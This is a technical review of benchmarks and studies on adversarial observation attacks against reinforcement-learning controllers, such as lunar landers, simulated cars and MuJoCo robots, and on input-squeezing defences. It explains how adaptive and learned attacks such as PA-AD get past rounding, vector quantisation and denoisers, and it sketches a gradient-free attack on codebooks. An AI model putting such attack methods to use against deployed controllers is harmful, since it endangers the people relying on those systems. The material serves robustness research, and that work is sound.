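Mohan and colleagues measured how rounding and smoothing affect controllers that were trained without them. Their benchmark, RoAd-RL, uses two simulated tasks. LunarLander gives the controller eight readings, and highway-v0, a motorway-driving task from highway-env, gives it 25. According to the Farama Foundation's *Observations* page, the controller in highway-env receives by default five numbers for each of five cars, including its own. One number records whether the car is present, two give its position and two its velocity. The simulator scales these values to a fixed range and gives the other cars' positions and velocities relative to the controlled car.

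The team trained agents for each task with three algorithms. DQN and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, which improves the policy directly in small steps) choose from a short list of actions, while SAC (soft actor-critic) outputs continuous commands such as a throttle setting. On LunarLander, the best average return over 200 consecutive training episodes was 273.4 for DQN, 286.0 for SAC and 122.5 for PPO. LunarLander counts as solved at 200 points, so the PPO agent never learned to land reliably. On the motorway task, the best averages were 19.1 for DQN, 28.1 for PPO and 163.5 for SAC.

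Each agent then faced FGSM, PGD, JSMA or no attack, with budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. Besides four-bit rounding, the three-step mean and the five-step median, the defences were:

- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01;
- rescaling to between −1 and 1 using the declared bounds;
- outlier clipping, which pulls in any reading more than four median absolute deviations from the normal value;
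- a detector that replaces a suspicious observation with the last one it considered clean.

Six agents, four attack settings and eight defence settings (counting "none") make 192 configurations. Each ran for 600 episodes, with 40 for every combination of three random seeds and five budgets.

### How the score works

Mohan and colleagues condense the five budgets into one number, the normalised area under the curve of return against budget:

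$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{0.05\,R_{\text{clean}}}\int_0^{0.05} R(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

Here $R(\varepsilon)$ is the average return at budget $\varepsilon$, with any defence switched on, and $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the return with neither attack nor defence. A score of 1 matches the clean return, and a negative score means the agent lost points on average.

The budgets are unevenly spaced, so they don't count equally. If the team used the trapezoid rule, the usual way to compute such an area from a few points, the return with the defence on and no attack (budget 0) gets only 5% of the weight. The four attack budgets get 10%, 20%, 40% and 25%, so the two largest account for nearly two thirds. With these weights, an agent that earns 270 points without an attack and 265, 250, 210 and 150 at the four attack budgets scores 0.78.

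Dividing by the clean return makes small differences in points look large when that return is close to zero. This probably happened with the LunarLander PPO agent, which scored −16.6 with outlier clipping under FGSM. If its clean return had been 122.5, that score would mean an average of about −2,000 points per episode, so a clean return much closer to zero is more likely. The agent's scores under attack were between 1.28 and 1.47 without a defence and between 1.51 and 1.76 with rounding, but this apparent gain may be only a few points. Mohan and colleagues describe the agent as close to random and warn against treating its scores as evidence of robustness.

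The motorway PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 in every published cell. The remaining four agents give the useful results:

| Agent and attack | No defence | Four-bit rounding | Three-step mean | Five-step median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.547 | 0.805 | 0.794 |
| LunarLander DQN, PGD | 0.848 | 0.429 | 0.871 | 0.847 |
| LunarLander DQN, JSMA | 0.920 | 0.431 | 0.885 | 0.886 |
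| LunarLander SAC, FGSM | 0.967 | 0.387 | 0.970 | 0.968 |
| LunarLander SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.346 | 0.752 | 0.656 |
| LunarLander SAC, JSMA | 0.802 | 0.285 | 0.837 | 0.819 |
| Motorway DQN, FGSM | 0.969 | 0.933 | 0.964 | 0.953 |
| Motorway DQN, PGD | 0.989 | 0.911 | 0.993 | 0.979 |
| Motorway DQN, JSMA | 1.001 | 0.938 | 0.993 | 0.989 |
| Motorway SAC, FGSM | 1.002 | 0.987 | 0.541 | 0.530 |
| Motorway SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.979 | 0.530 | 0.546 |
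| Motorway SAC, JSMA | 1.003 | 0.982 | 0.547 | 0.549 |

### Rounding and smoothing on the lander

Rounding worsened the results of both competent lander agents under every attack, by between 0.24 and 0.58. If the clean returns in the test were close to the best training averages, SAC under PGD averaged about 169 points without a defence, 99 with rounding and 215 with the three-step mean.

That last figure is the best result for smoothing in the benchmark. The mean won back about 40% of what PGD had cost. Elsewhere on the lander it changed the score by less than 0.04 in either direction, and some of those differences are probably chance. The paper gives no error bars. If returns vary by about 100 points from episode to episode, which is plausible when a crash and a landing differ by 200, a single score is uncertain by roughly 0.02 to 0.03. The rise from 0.793 to 0.805 for DQN under FGSM is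 smaller than that. (The comparison is a little more precise than this suggests, because every configuration starts from the same random seeds.)

Mohan and colleagues think the mean beat the median because the false readings are correlated over time, so they don't look like isolated outliers. That explains why the median did badly but not why the mean did well, since averaging doesn't reduce a constant push. Pushes that alternate in direction would explain both. The mean largely cancels them, but three of the five readings in the median's window are pushed the same way, so the median keeps the full push. Recording the pushes over a few episodes would show whether PGD behaves this way against SAC.

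### How much damage rounding does by itself

A low score with rounding could mean that the policy performs badly on rounded readings, or that the attack works better on a rounded input. The return with rounding but no attack would distinguish the two explanations. The 192 configurations include 42 with a defence and no attack, but Mohan and colleagues publish no scores for them and don't list the returns at budget 0 separately. Their package page shows a command that accepts a defence and a budget of 0, so anyone with the trained agents could produce the missing figures.

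The published scores still provide some evidence that an attack's strength had little to do with the result once rounding was added. Without a defence, FGSM was the most harmful attack on the DQN lander and JSMA the least, but with rounding, FGSM gave the highest score. SAC is an even clearer case, since FGSM alone reduced its return by 3%, while FGSM and rounding together reduced it by 61%.

The attack also probably left the input that SAC received unchanged on most steps. SAC's FGSM and PGD budgets limit the Euclidean length of the change, so an attacker who spreads the largest budget, 0.05, evenly over the eight readings moves each by about 0.018. If the bins follow the ranges declared in version 2 and readings are evenly spread within them, this changes the rounded input on at most 30% of steps. A budget of 0.01 changes it on at most 6%. Changes will be more common near the pad, where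 zero lies on a bin edge, but it is hard to see how such infrequent changes could account for most of the loss.

The same figures also put an upper bound on the harm from rounding alone. If an attack never raises the average return, the clean score with rounding must be at least as high as the best score under attack, which is 0.547 for DQN and 0.387 for SAC. Rounding alone therefore reduces the clean return by at most 45% for DQN and 61% for SAC. The true loss is probably not far below those limits, but confirming this would require a clean test with rounding.

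The noise defence, which adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, lowered SAC's score under FGSM from 0.967 to 0.827. Four-bit rounding over the version 2 ranges typically produces errors of about 0.06 for position and 0.19 for velocity, about six and nineteen times that standard deviation.

The lander's engines may partly explain why SAC tolerates so little error. According to Gymnasium's documentation, the main engine is off for any command below 0 and runs at half power at 0. The side engines fire only when their command is above 0.5 or below -0.5. Although SAC's output is continuous, a tiny change near one of these thresholds can switch an engine on or off.

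Two other defences did even more harm. With the detector on, the DQN lander scored −2.018, −2.019 and −2.027 under the three attacks, or about −550 points per episode. Scores this similar under such different attacks must come almost entirely from the detector. Outlier clipping gave scores between −0.45 and −0.50, which the leg-contact readings may partly explain. Each reading is 0 throughout the flight, so its median absolute deviation is 0, and the first 1 at touchdown exceeds any multiple of that. If the library applies its rule literally to recent readings, clipping would change that 1 to 0, and the policy would not receive the contact signal.

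### The missing range

All these estimates depend on the range over which the library rounds. The paper gives the bit depth but not the range, and the package page describes the defence only as quantising observations to N bits. The choice matters a great deal:

| Assumed range | Bin width for horizontal position | Bin width for vertical velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Declared in LunarLander version 2 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
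| Declared with positions up to ±90 | 12 | 0.67 |
| 0 to 1, with the same spacing continued outside it | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 0 to 1, with clipping | 0.067, but every position left of the pad becomes 0 | 0.067, but every falling speed becomes 0 |

The Farama Foundation's *MO-Lunar-Lander* page, which covers a variant of the task with several separate rewards, lists the ±90 range for both position coordinates. Rounding to four bits over that range puts the two central levels at −6 and 6, so a craft slightly to the right of the pad would appear to be far off the screen.

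A programmer could just as easily arrive at one of the ranges from 0 to 1, in the last two rows, by copying an image squeezer, such as the one in Nicolae and colleagues' toolbox, without rescaling the readings.

The rounded DQN and SAC agents still earned a positive return on average. That makes the ±90 range and the clipped range less likely, because a controller that can't tell its position or falling speed should crash nearly every time. It doesn't show which of the remaining two is right. A bin width of 0.067 gives a typical rounding error of 0.019, twice the noise that already hurt SAC, so it could plausibly do serious damage as well. At that width, an attack would cross bin edges far more often, which would weaken the argument that the attack rarely changed SAC's input.

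If the range caused the drop in performance, the result reflects this squeezer more than rounding in general. Fitting the rounding levels to the values that occur in flight might make the drop much smaller. The test used one bit depth over one unknown range, so it can't rule this out.

### Why the attacks did so little on the motorway

On the motorway, the attacks barely lowered any agent's score. Mohan and colleagues conclude that the task is largely robust to attack, but the agents and budgets could also explain this result.

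The PPO agent probably ignores its readings. According to the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page, an episode lasts 40 seconds, or 40 decisions. The default reward for each decision is −1 for a collision, up to 0.1 for keeping to the right and up to 0.4 for speeds between 20 and 30 metres per second. The simulator then normalises the total. If it maps the worst value, −1, to 0 and the best, 0.5, to 1, a car that never crashes and never exceeds 20 metres per second earns between 0.67 and 0.73 per decision. The average over the four possible starting lanes is 28.0 points per episode. The PPO agent's best training average was 28.1, almost exactly what a policy that always chooses "slower" would earn. Neither an attack nor a defence could change such a policy's behaviour, so it would score 1.000 in every cell, as this agent did.

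By the same calculation, the DQN agent did worse than a car that simply slows down. Its best training average was only 19.1, so its score had less room to fall.

The attacks on SAC were also much weaker than those on DQN. Under an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05, FGSM moves each of DQN's 25 readings by 0.05, so the overall change has a Euclidean length of 0.25. SAC's budget for FGSM and PGD limits that length to 0.05, a fifth as much, unless the library rescales the budget. SAC's scores of 1.00 therefore don't show that it would resist the attack DQN faced.

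### Rounding is cheap for the car, but smoothing is not

Rounding reduced the motorway agents' return only slightly, by 0.04 to 0.08 for DQN and about 0.02 for SAC. The SAC result is more informative because this agent clearly relies on its current readings. It lost nearly half its return when a defence combined them with older ones.

Here the smoothing itself almost certainly lowered SAC's score. The attacks alone left its return unchanged, but with the three-step mean it scored 0.541, 0.530 and 0.547 under the three attacks, so its clean score with the mean on must also be close to 0.54. The abstract describes temporal smoothing as consistently strong, which fits the lander results but not these.

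Delay is the most likely cause. At the default settings, the three-step mean delays the car's readings by a second. DQN chooses among broad manoeuvres such as changing lane, and the simulator handles the steering. A continuous controller such as SAC has to correct the car's path itself, which is much harder with old readings. The results for the other defences are consistent with this explanation. SAC scored only 0.30 to 0.32 with outlier clipping and 0.15 to 0.17 with the detector, both of which also use past readings. It scored at least 0.979 with noise or rounding, which use only the current reading.

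There is reason for doubt, however, because SAC scored about the same with the five-step median as with the three-step mean, even though the median lags twice as much. Perhaps one step of delay is enough to make the car crash or leave the road, so more delay can't do much further harm.

The length of a step is also uncertain. With default settings, SAC could earn at most 1 point per decision and 40 per episode, but its best training average was 163.5, so Mohan and colleagues must have changed the episode length, the decision rate or the reward for this agent. If the agent made five decisions per second, the mean's delay would be 0.2 seconds instead of 1 second.

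Smoothing could also fail for a reason unrelated to delay. By default, highway-env lists the neighbouring cars in sorted order, so when one car overtakes another, a row can switch from one car to the other. A filter over time would then average the positions of two different cars and show the controller a car that doesn't exist. The lander's readings never swap places. One could test the two explanations by giving SAC the complete observation from one step earlier, without averaging. If its return fell by the same amount, delay would be the cause.

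### What the benchmark leaves open

Because the attacks are static, even the rounded lander's low scores are probably optimistic, and so are the gains from smoothing.

PGD may be too weak even as a static attack, since it did less damage than FGSM on the DQN lander. Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single step is enough to change the agent's decision, but PGD's steps may also have been too small to use the full perturbation budget.

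The training table lists one result for each task and algorithm, so there was apparently one agent of each kind. The three random seeds vary only the test episodes. Two DQN agents with equal clean returns can respond differently to the same error, because ordinary training does not reward a policy for tolerating false readings. The lander results therefore come from only two competent agents, and the finding that rounding does little harm on the motorway comes mostly from one.

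### Averaging three defences on the motorway

A year earlier, the same group had found a far more destructive attack on motorway driving. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) trained one DQN agent for 6,000 episodes and attacked it with FGSM. Two of their defences simplify the observation in a way related to rounding and temporal smoothing, which they did not test.

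An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. The study's autoencoder passed the 25 readings through a layer of 64 units and learned from 5,000 clean observations. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the directions in which clean observations vary most. Either method should remove changes that don't resemble normal traffic. The third defence added small random noise. The study also tested an ensemble, which gave the policy the average of the three processed observations.

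They ran 100 episodes of each condition, on the motorway and on a simpler task in which traffic merges:

| Condition | Motorway reward | Motorway collision rate | Merging reward | Merging collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 | 0.03 | 11.93 | 0.01 |
| FGSM, no defence | 5.87 | 0.50 | 2.90 | 0.69 |
| FGSM, noise | 6.57 | 0.25 | 7.85 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, autoencoder | 6.94 | 0.24 | 7.83 | 0.39 |
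| FGSM, PCA | 7.15 | 0.26 | 8.07 | 0.39 |
| FGSM, average of all three | 18.38 | 0.09 | 11.49 | 0.02 |

On the motorway, each defence alone recovered at most 5% of the lost reward, while their average recovered half. In the merging task, the average recovered 95%.

This is surprising because the noisy copy still contains the whole attack. If the autoencoder and PCA had removed the attack, averaging their outputs with that copy would have put a third of it back. The average can do better than all three only if their errors partly cancel. A likely reason is that the autoencoder and PCA introduce substantial errors of their own, which averaging reduces. Running each defence without an attack would show how large those errors are, but the study has no such runs.

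The noise defence adds noise and then clips every value to between 0 and 1, but highway-env's relative positions and speeds are often negative. In an example from the Farama Foundation's documentation, a car 8 metres ahead is travelling 1.5 metres per second slower than the controlled car, which the simulator encodes as −0.075. Clipping changes this to 0, the value for two cars travelling at the same speed. If the study used these default readings, its noise defence also crudely squeezed the inputs, so its effect can't be attributed to the noise alone.

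### Why FGSM did so much more harm in 2025

FGSM reduced the 2025 agent's reward by 81%. In RoAd-RL, the DQN agent on the same kind of task scored 0.969 under FGSM. Even if that agent's entire loss occurred at the largest perturbation budget, which has a weight of 25%, it would have lost only about 12% of its return there.

The most likely explanation is the size of the attack. Mohan and colleagues don't report the attack budget they used in 2025, and it may have been well above 0.05. In the documentation's example, positions range up to 100 metres and speeds up to 20 metres per second. A change of 0.05 is then 5 metres or 1 metre per second, which a car with a reasonable safety distance can often tolerate. A change of 0.3 would be 30 metres, enough to hide an imminent collision.

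The agents also differed. The 2025 agent earned 30.63 points and seldom crashed, so its score could fall much further than that of an agent whose best training average was 19.1. A policy that drives fast through traffic has to react to other cars, and an attacker can exploit those reactions.

Different simulator settings might contribute too. The 2025 study reports a standard deviation of 20.99 for the clean motorway reward. Under the default settings, returns fall between 0 and 40, so with a mean of 30.63 the standard deviation couldn't exceed about 17. Some episodes must therefore have earned more than 40, and the rewards in the two papers may not be on the same scale. Attacking both agents with the same range of budgets, in the same simulator version, would show which of these differences matters most.

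### Does squeezing suit images better?

Mohan and colleagues suggest, based on the lander results, that squeezing may suit high-dimensional images better than short vectors of continuous readings. Their benchmark can't test this directly because neither task uses images. The motorway results also count against the simplest version of the idea, because SAC kept about 98% of its return with four-bit rounding on a vector of only twenty-five numbers.

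The two tasks differ in more than the number of readings. The lander must control its speed and tilt closely just before touchdown, while a car on a straight road has more room for error. The motorway readings are already scaled to a common range, so four bits are less likely to be wasted on values that never occur. The lander's policy might also have worked with coarse readings if it had trained on them. *Just Round* (2022), a study of simulated walking robots, supports that last possibility because agents that learned from rounded readings finished within a standard deviation of those that learned from unrounded ones.

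The suggestion also combines two claims, that rounding does less harm to clean images and that it protects them better. The first is well supported, because averaging over many pixels reduces the rounding error and Poudel's Pong agent played perfectly on rounded images. The evidence for the second is much weaker, because the attack on that agent made changes too small for an ordinary image file to store.

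Rounding images can be useless against a stronger attack. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes an attack on OpenVLA and $\pi_0$-FAST, two models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. With bit-depth reduction, the attack still succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, far above the clean baselines of 23% and 14%. The attack is "unrestricted", meaning it does not have to keep each pixel close to its original value, so rounding had little chance of removing it. Even so, having many input pixels does not by itself make a camera-driven controller safe.

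RoAd-RL appears to be the only published benchmark that adds rounding to finished controllers with sensor-vector inputs. The most similar work is *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022), which also protects policies after training. Its defence tries to detect and repair attacked observations, and the tests cover four attacks on five continuous-control tasks. Because this defence uses a learned denoiser instead of a fixed squeezer, those tests can't show whether the lander's heavy losses from rounding are typical.

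## Experiments that train the controller on squeezed inputs

Luu and colleagues trained their controllers on squeezed readings from the first step. They used robots simulated in MuJoCo, a standard physics engine in this field, and compared rounding, vector quantisation and two learned denoisers. Unlike Mohan and colleagues, they also ran adaptive attacks.

### What the policy reads and what the critics read

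The controllers use SAC, which trains two kinds of network together. The policy chooses actions. The *critics* estimate how much return an action will bring from a given state, and training shifts the policy towards actions that the critics rate highly. Luu and colleagues squeeze the policy's input and leave the critics' input alone. A training step goes as follows:

1. The policy reads the squeezed state $T(s)$ and picks an action $a$.
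2. The program stores the original state $s$, the action, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ in a memory called the replay buffer.
3. It draws a batch of stored experiences and moves the critics' estimates towards the target $y$ below.
4. It adjusts the policy so that the actions it picks from $T(s)$ get high ratings from the critics, which judge them at the true state $s$.

$$y = r + \gamma\left[\min_{i=1,2} Q_i(s', a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid T(s'))\right]$$

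Here $a'$ is the action the policy picks given the squeezed next state. Using the lower of the critics' two estimates, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, guards against overestimation, and the last term rewards the policy for varying its actions. The critics are used only in training, so an attacker can't distort their estimates and there is no reason to squeeze their inputs.

Exact critics probably make learning easier too. *Just Round* rounded the observations in the training memory, so its critics also learned from rounded data. Its PPO agents needed only one decimal place, but its SAC agents needed two, probably because two stored experiences can round to the same state and action but have different rewards, which gives the critic contradictory data. On the robots Walker2d and Ant, which both studies used, Luu and colleagues trained SAC with bins 0.1 and 0.05 wide, compared with the 0.01 that SAC needed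 in *Just Round*. The studies may scale the readings differently, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

### Five robots and two squeezers

In Inverted Pendulum, a cart balances a pole, and in Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. Hopper, Walker2d and Ant have one, two and four legs and earn reward mainly for moving forward.

| Robot | Readings | Training steps | Budget ε | Bin width Δ | ε/Δ | Codebook entries |
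|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 4 | 200,000 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 300,000 |
| Reacher | 11 | 200,000 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 200,000 |
| Hopper | 11 | 1,000,000 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 500,000 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 3,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100,000 |
| Ant | 111 | 3,000,000 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 | 500,000 |

For rounding, Luu and colleagues set a bin width directly instead of a number of bits, and used the same width for every reading of a robot. They tried four widths per task and kept the best. On Inverted Pendulum, Reacher and Ant, the chosen bins are too narrow to absorb the attack. Wider bins might have done better, but the search hardly covered them. To hide a full push, bins would need to be at least 0.6 wide on Inverted Pendulum and 0.3 on Ant, and the widest they tried on either was 0.2.

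For vector quantisation, the K-means algorithm produced the *codebook*, the list of typical states. K-means assigns each state to the nearest entry, moves each entry to the average of the states assigned to it, and repeats. The robot reaches new states as it improves, so the codebook keeps changing during training, but it stays fixed at deployment.

The codebooks are long relative to the training runs. The pendulum's has 300,000 entries, although the agent trained for only 200,000 steps, so it could hold an entry for every state the agent visited. Hopper's has one entry for every two training steps and Ant's one for every six. Walker2d's 100,000 entries lie outside the range that the paper lists for its search on that robot, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint. With codebooks this long, vector quantisation replaces the reported observation with a similar one from the robot's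 own past, rather than rounding it.

### Five attacks

All five attacks may change every reading by up to $\varepsilon$:

- *Random* adds uniform random noise.
- *Action Diff*, which Zhang and colleagues devised, looks for the false observation that changes the policy's choice of action the most. It measures the change by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise.
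- *Min Q* looks for the false observation that leads the policy to the action a critic rates worst in the true state.
- *Robust Sarsa*, also from Zhang and colleagues, does the same with a critic that the attacker trains specially for the purpose.
- *PA-AD* learns how to attack by reinforcement learning.

Action Diff, Min Q and Robust Sarsa use ten steps of PGD and optimise the attack at each moment separately. PA-AD can plan ahead, for instance by accepting a small loss now to make the robot fall later. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced PA-AD, which splits the attacker into two parts. A "director" network receives the true state and chooses the direction in which to push the robot's behaviour. An "actor" then uses the victim's gradient to find the false observation that pushes the behaviour in that direction. The director's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed.

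In the static tests, Luu and colleagues computed each attack on the policy alone, then passed the result through the squeezer. In the adaptive tests, they computed gradients through the squeezer for the three PGD attacks and trained PA-AD against the policy with the squeezer attached. Each reported number is an average over five runs of 50 episodes each.

### Returns with and without an attack

Averaged over the five tasks, rounding raised return over plain SAC by 31% in the static tests and 20% in the adaptive ones. Vector quantisation raised it by 55% and 50%. These percentages are based on averages over six conditions, though, including clean inputs and random noise, where plain SAC does well anyway. Much of the gain from vector quantisation also came from Ant, where return rose by 112% in the adaptive tests, compared with 26% to 46% on the other robots.

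The individual results are more useful. The last column gives the lowest average under any attack, static or adaptive, because a real attacker would pick whichever works best.

| Robot | Agent | Clean return | PA-AD, static | PA-AD, adaptive | Lowest under any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | Plain SAC | 1000 | 188 | 188 | 89 |
| | Rounding | 1000 | 789 | 223 | 223 |
| | Vector quantisation | 1000 | 703 | 597 | 597 |
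| Reacher | Plain SAC | −3.68 | −21.36 | −21.36 | −32.31 |
| | Rounding | −3.76 | −17.30 | −19.91 | −27.37 |
| | Vector quantisation | −4.46 | −14.1 | −14.90 | −19.02 |
| Hopper | Plain SAC | 3476 | 1028 | 1028 | 1028 |
| | Rounding | 3516 | 1774 | 1521 | 1521 |
| | Vector quantisation | 3253 | 2997 | 2634 | 2369 |
| Walker2d | Plain SAC | 6242 | 1782 | 1782 | 1782 |
| | Rounding | 6266 | 5968 | 4019 | 4019 |
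| | Vector quantisation | 5455 | 5211 | 5193 | 4823 |
| Ant | Plain SAC | 6859 | −962 | −962 | −962 |
| | Rounding | 6543 | 899 | 719 | 719 |
| | Vector quantisation | 4785 | 4569 | 4103 | 4103 |

Rounding barely reduced clean return, with the largest drop being 5% on Ant. Its protection varied widely. On Ant, the robot kept about a tenth of its clean return under the worst attack, which is better than moving backwards, but the controller barely worked. On Walker2d, it kept 95% of its clean return under static PA-AD and 64% under the adaptive version, although the adaptive figure has a standard deviation of 1558.

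The Walker2d result is surprising because rounding does not make the disturbance smaller there. A full static push typically changes each reading the policy receives by 0.07, compared with 0.05 without rounding. The policy must therefore have become less sensitive to such changes. It presumably had to, because two almost identical poses can differ by one rounding level in several readings, and the robot can only walk smoothly if its actions are similar for both. Removing the squeezer from the trained agent and attacking it again would test this.

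Vector quantisation protected better under the worst attack on every robot, but it also reduced clean return more, by 30% on Ant and 13% on Walker2d. The codebook may merge states that need different actions, or its constant changes may have slowed learning. Unfamiliar inputs can't be the reason, because these agents trained with the squeezer.

Whether vector quantisation is worth its lower return in unattacked episodes depends on how often attacks occur. If every attacked episode faced adaptive PA-AD, vector quantisation on Ant would give a higher average return than plain SAC once attackers interfered with more than about 29% of episodes. On Walker2d the break-even point would be 19%. A designer who cares mainly about avoiding the worst outcome would accept the lower return at a much lower rate of attack.

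The denoisers are defences with usable gradients. Each is an autoencoder that learned to reconstruct true states from attacked ones after the policy had finished training. By the same measure as above, the two versions improved on plain SAC by about 24% and 27% in the static tests, but by only about 5% in the adaptive ones. On Inverted Pendulum, one of them scored 121 under adaptive PA-AD, lower than the 188 without any defence. An attacker can follow the gradient through a denoiser and manipulate its output, so the denoiser gives the attacker a second network to exploit.

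### Why rounding seemed to work on the pendulum

With rounding, the pendulum's score under PA-AD fell from 789 in the static test to 223 in the adaptive one. Plain SAC scored 188, so the adaptive attack removed nearly all of the apparent protection.

The static score probably reflects an attacker trained on the wrong system rather than protection from the squeezer, since rounding here leaves more than nine tenths of a full push in place. While the attacker was learning, the policy ran without the squeezer, so its network received in-between values it had never seen in training. In an unstable system such as a balanced pole, small differences in how the policy responds quickly change what happens next, and an attack that depends on timing will miss.

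The adaptive tests on the same robot also show that gradient attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. Rounding scored 934 under adaptive Action Diff and 946 under adaptive Min Q, close to the perfect score of 1000, but PA-AD lowered the score to 223 with changes within the same budget.

Hidden gradients can be at most part of the reason. Action Diff and Min Q were also fairly weak against plain SAC, where nothing hides the gradient, and left it with returns of 638 and 736. Toppling a pole takes a series of pushes in the right order, so an attack that considers a single moment is poorly suited to it. On Ant, the gradient clearly got through the rounding step. Adaptive Action Diff cut the return to 877, compared with 5445 under random noise, and an attack with no gradient to follow would have done no better than the noise.

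### Did the attacks on vector quantisation get stuck?

An attacker who knows the defence can fall back on the static attack, so a well-designed adaptive attack should never do less damage than the static one. Against vector quantisation, however, the adaptive form of Action Diff did less damage than the static form on four of the five robots. Three of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but on Reacher the static attack lowered the return to −19.02 and the adaptive one only to −15.83. Athalye and colleagues attribute this kind of anomaly to hidden gradients.

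Here the formula explains it. The adaptive attack looks for a false state $\tilde{s}$ that maximises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid T(s)) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid T(\tilde{s}))\right)$$

When the true and false states share a codebook entry, the two distributions are identical and the divergence is at its minimum of zero. The gradient is therefore also zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. BPDA treats the squeezer's slope as 1, but this doesn't help because the zero gradient comes from the divergence, not the squeezer. The attack can make progress only if it starts from a point that already maps to a different entry.

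Min Q does not have this problem, because its gradient is generally not zero at the true state. Luu and colleagues also treat the quantiser's slope as 1 when they compute gradients. As one would expect, adaptive Min Q did more damage than static Min Q on four of the five robots. On Walker2d it was the most harmful attack against vector quantisation, reducing the return to 4823.

PA-AD's results against vector quantisation may also be unreliable, because its actor needs the victim's gradient to turn the director's plan into a false observation. The learned attackers may not have been fully trained either. Against plain SAC on Reacher, PA-AD reduced the return to −21.36, while the simpler Action Diff attack reduced it to −32.31. An ideal learned attacker would do at least as well as any simpler attack with the same budget.

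Later work has tested defences much harder. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, ran 2,328 learned attackers against each method, where earlier studies had used between 30 and 216. Learned attackers vary a lot with their training settings, and only the most successful one matters for safety. (The same paper corrects the constant $\kappa$ in the bound on lost return to $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 1% larger than the old value at $\gamma = 0.99$.)

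An attacker could also work without gradients. A codebook is a finite list, so the attacker can move the observation towards each nearby entry in turn, check whether the quantiser now selects it, and keep the entry that leads to the worst action. Nobody appears to have tried this on these robots, so the result of 4103 on Ant is best read as an upper estimate of what vector quantisation preserves.

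### Were the states normalised?

A budget of 0.15 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the readings. Zhang and colleagues apply their budgets for MuJoCo robots to *normalised* states, in which each reading is rescaled by its typical variation. Luu and colleagues do not describe this step, and they use a single bin width for all of a robot's readings, from joint angles to velocities.

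The standard version of the pendulum task ends an episode as soon as the pole tilts by more than 0.2 radians. If the readings were in physical units, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 could make every permitted tilt read as zero, and the policy would have to balance the pole from its velocity readings, which the attacker could also shift by 0.3. Yet the agent with vector quantisation scored 597 out of 1000 under adaptive PA-AD. That score is easier to believe if the states were normalised, or if PA-AD fell well short of the strongest possible attack.

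How coarse the squeezing was depends on whether the bins were applied to physical units or to normalised readings. In physical units, Hopper's bin width of 0.15 would give steps of nearly nine degrees for an angle and very fine steps for a fast-changing velocity. On normalised readings that mostly stay within three standard deviations of their average, the same width would give about 40 levels per reading, or between five and six bits. Ant's and the pendulum's bins would give about 120 levels, close to seven bits. Only Reacher's, with about 15 levels, would be as coarse as four-bit rounding.

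### Bin width, codebook size and computing time

Luu and colleagues varied the bin width on Hopper and measured the return under Random, Action Diff and Min Q attacks at several budgets. With bins of 0.05, the agent was about as vulnerable as plain SAC. Wider bins gave more protection up to a point, but bins that were too coarse for the task sharply lowered the clean return, even though the agent had trained with them.

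On Reacher, vector quantisation gave strong protection at every codebook size tested. If the protection came from wide gaps between entries, larger codebooks should have weakened it. It may come instead from the entries being states that the robot visits. Changing many readings at once usually gives a combination that no real movement would produce, and the nearest entry may then lie close to the true state. The test can't settle this, because the controller trained on Reacher for only 200,000 steps, and a codebook with more entries than that can hardly divide the visited states any more finely.

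Vector quantisation roughly doubled the training time on Ant, mainly because of K-means:

| Agent on Ant | Training, hours per million steps | Running 50 episodes, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 5.28 | 91 |
| Rounding | 5.38 | 91.5 |
| Vector quantisation | 10.54 | 109.5 |
| Denoisers | no retraining of the policy | 92.5 |

Training a denoiser took another 15 to 20 minutes. On Hopper, vector quantisation with 500,000 entries took 2.5 times as long to train as rounding. Vector quantisation also uses a lot of memory. The codebook for Ant holds 500,000 entries of 111 numbers each, which take up about 220 megabytes at 32-bit precision. A typical SAC policy for the same robot has roughly 100,000 weights and takes up less than half a megabyte.

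A variant that needs less computation gives each reading its own short list of levels. In a companion study, Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used 8 or 16 levels per reading, which added only about 5% to the training time. They tested it against the Random, Action Diff and Min Q attacks, so it is unclear how well levels this coarse would work against a learned attacker.

### Controllers that calculate in whole numbers

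Engineers also round a controller's inputs for efficiency rather than security. In *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, Kresse and Lampert (2025) trained policies for small programmable chips that handle whole numbers far more efficiently than decimals. They trained with the network's inputs, weights and internal values all rounded. Their results show how few bits a controller can work with if it is trained with the rounding in place and the rounding levels fit the data.

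Their input quantiser avoids two faults of simple four-bit rounding over declared ranges. For a normalised reading $x$ and $b$ bits, it computes

$$Q_b(x) = \frac{s}{2^{b-1}}\;\mathrm{clip}\left(\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}\,2^{b-1}\right),\; -2^{b-1},\; 2^{b-1}-1\right)$$

The scale $s$ sets the range. The program estimates it from the first 300 training steps, using a high percentile of the values, and then adjusts it by gradient descent along with the network. The levels therefore cover the values the robot produces rather than a range declared in advance. Zero is always one of the levels, so a reading that hovers around zero doesn't flip between two large values.

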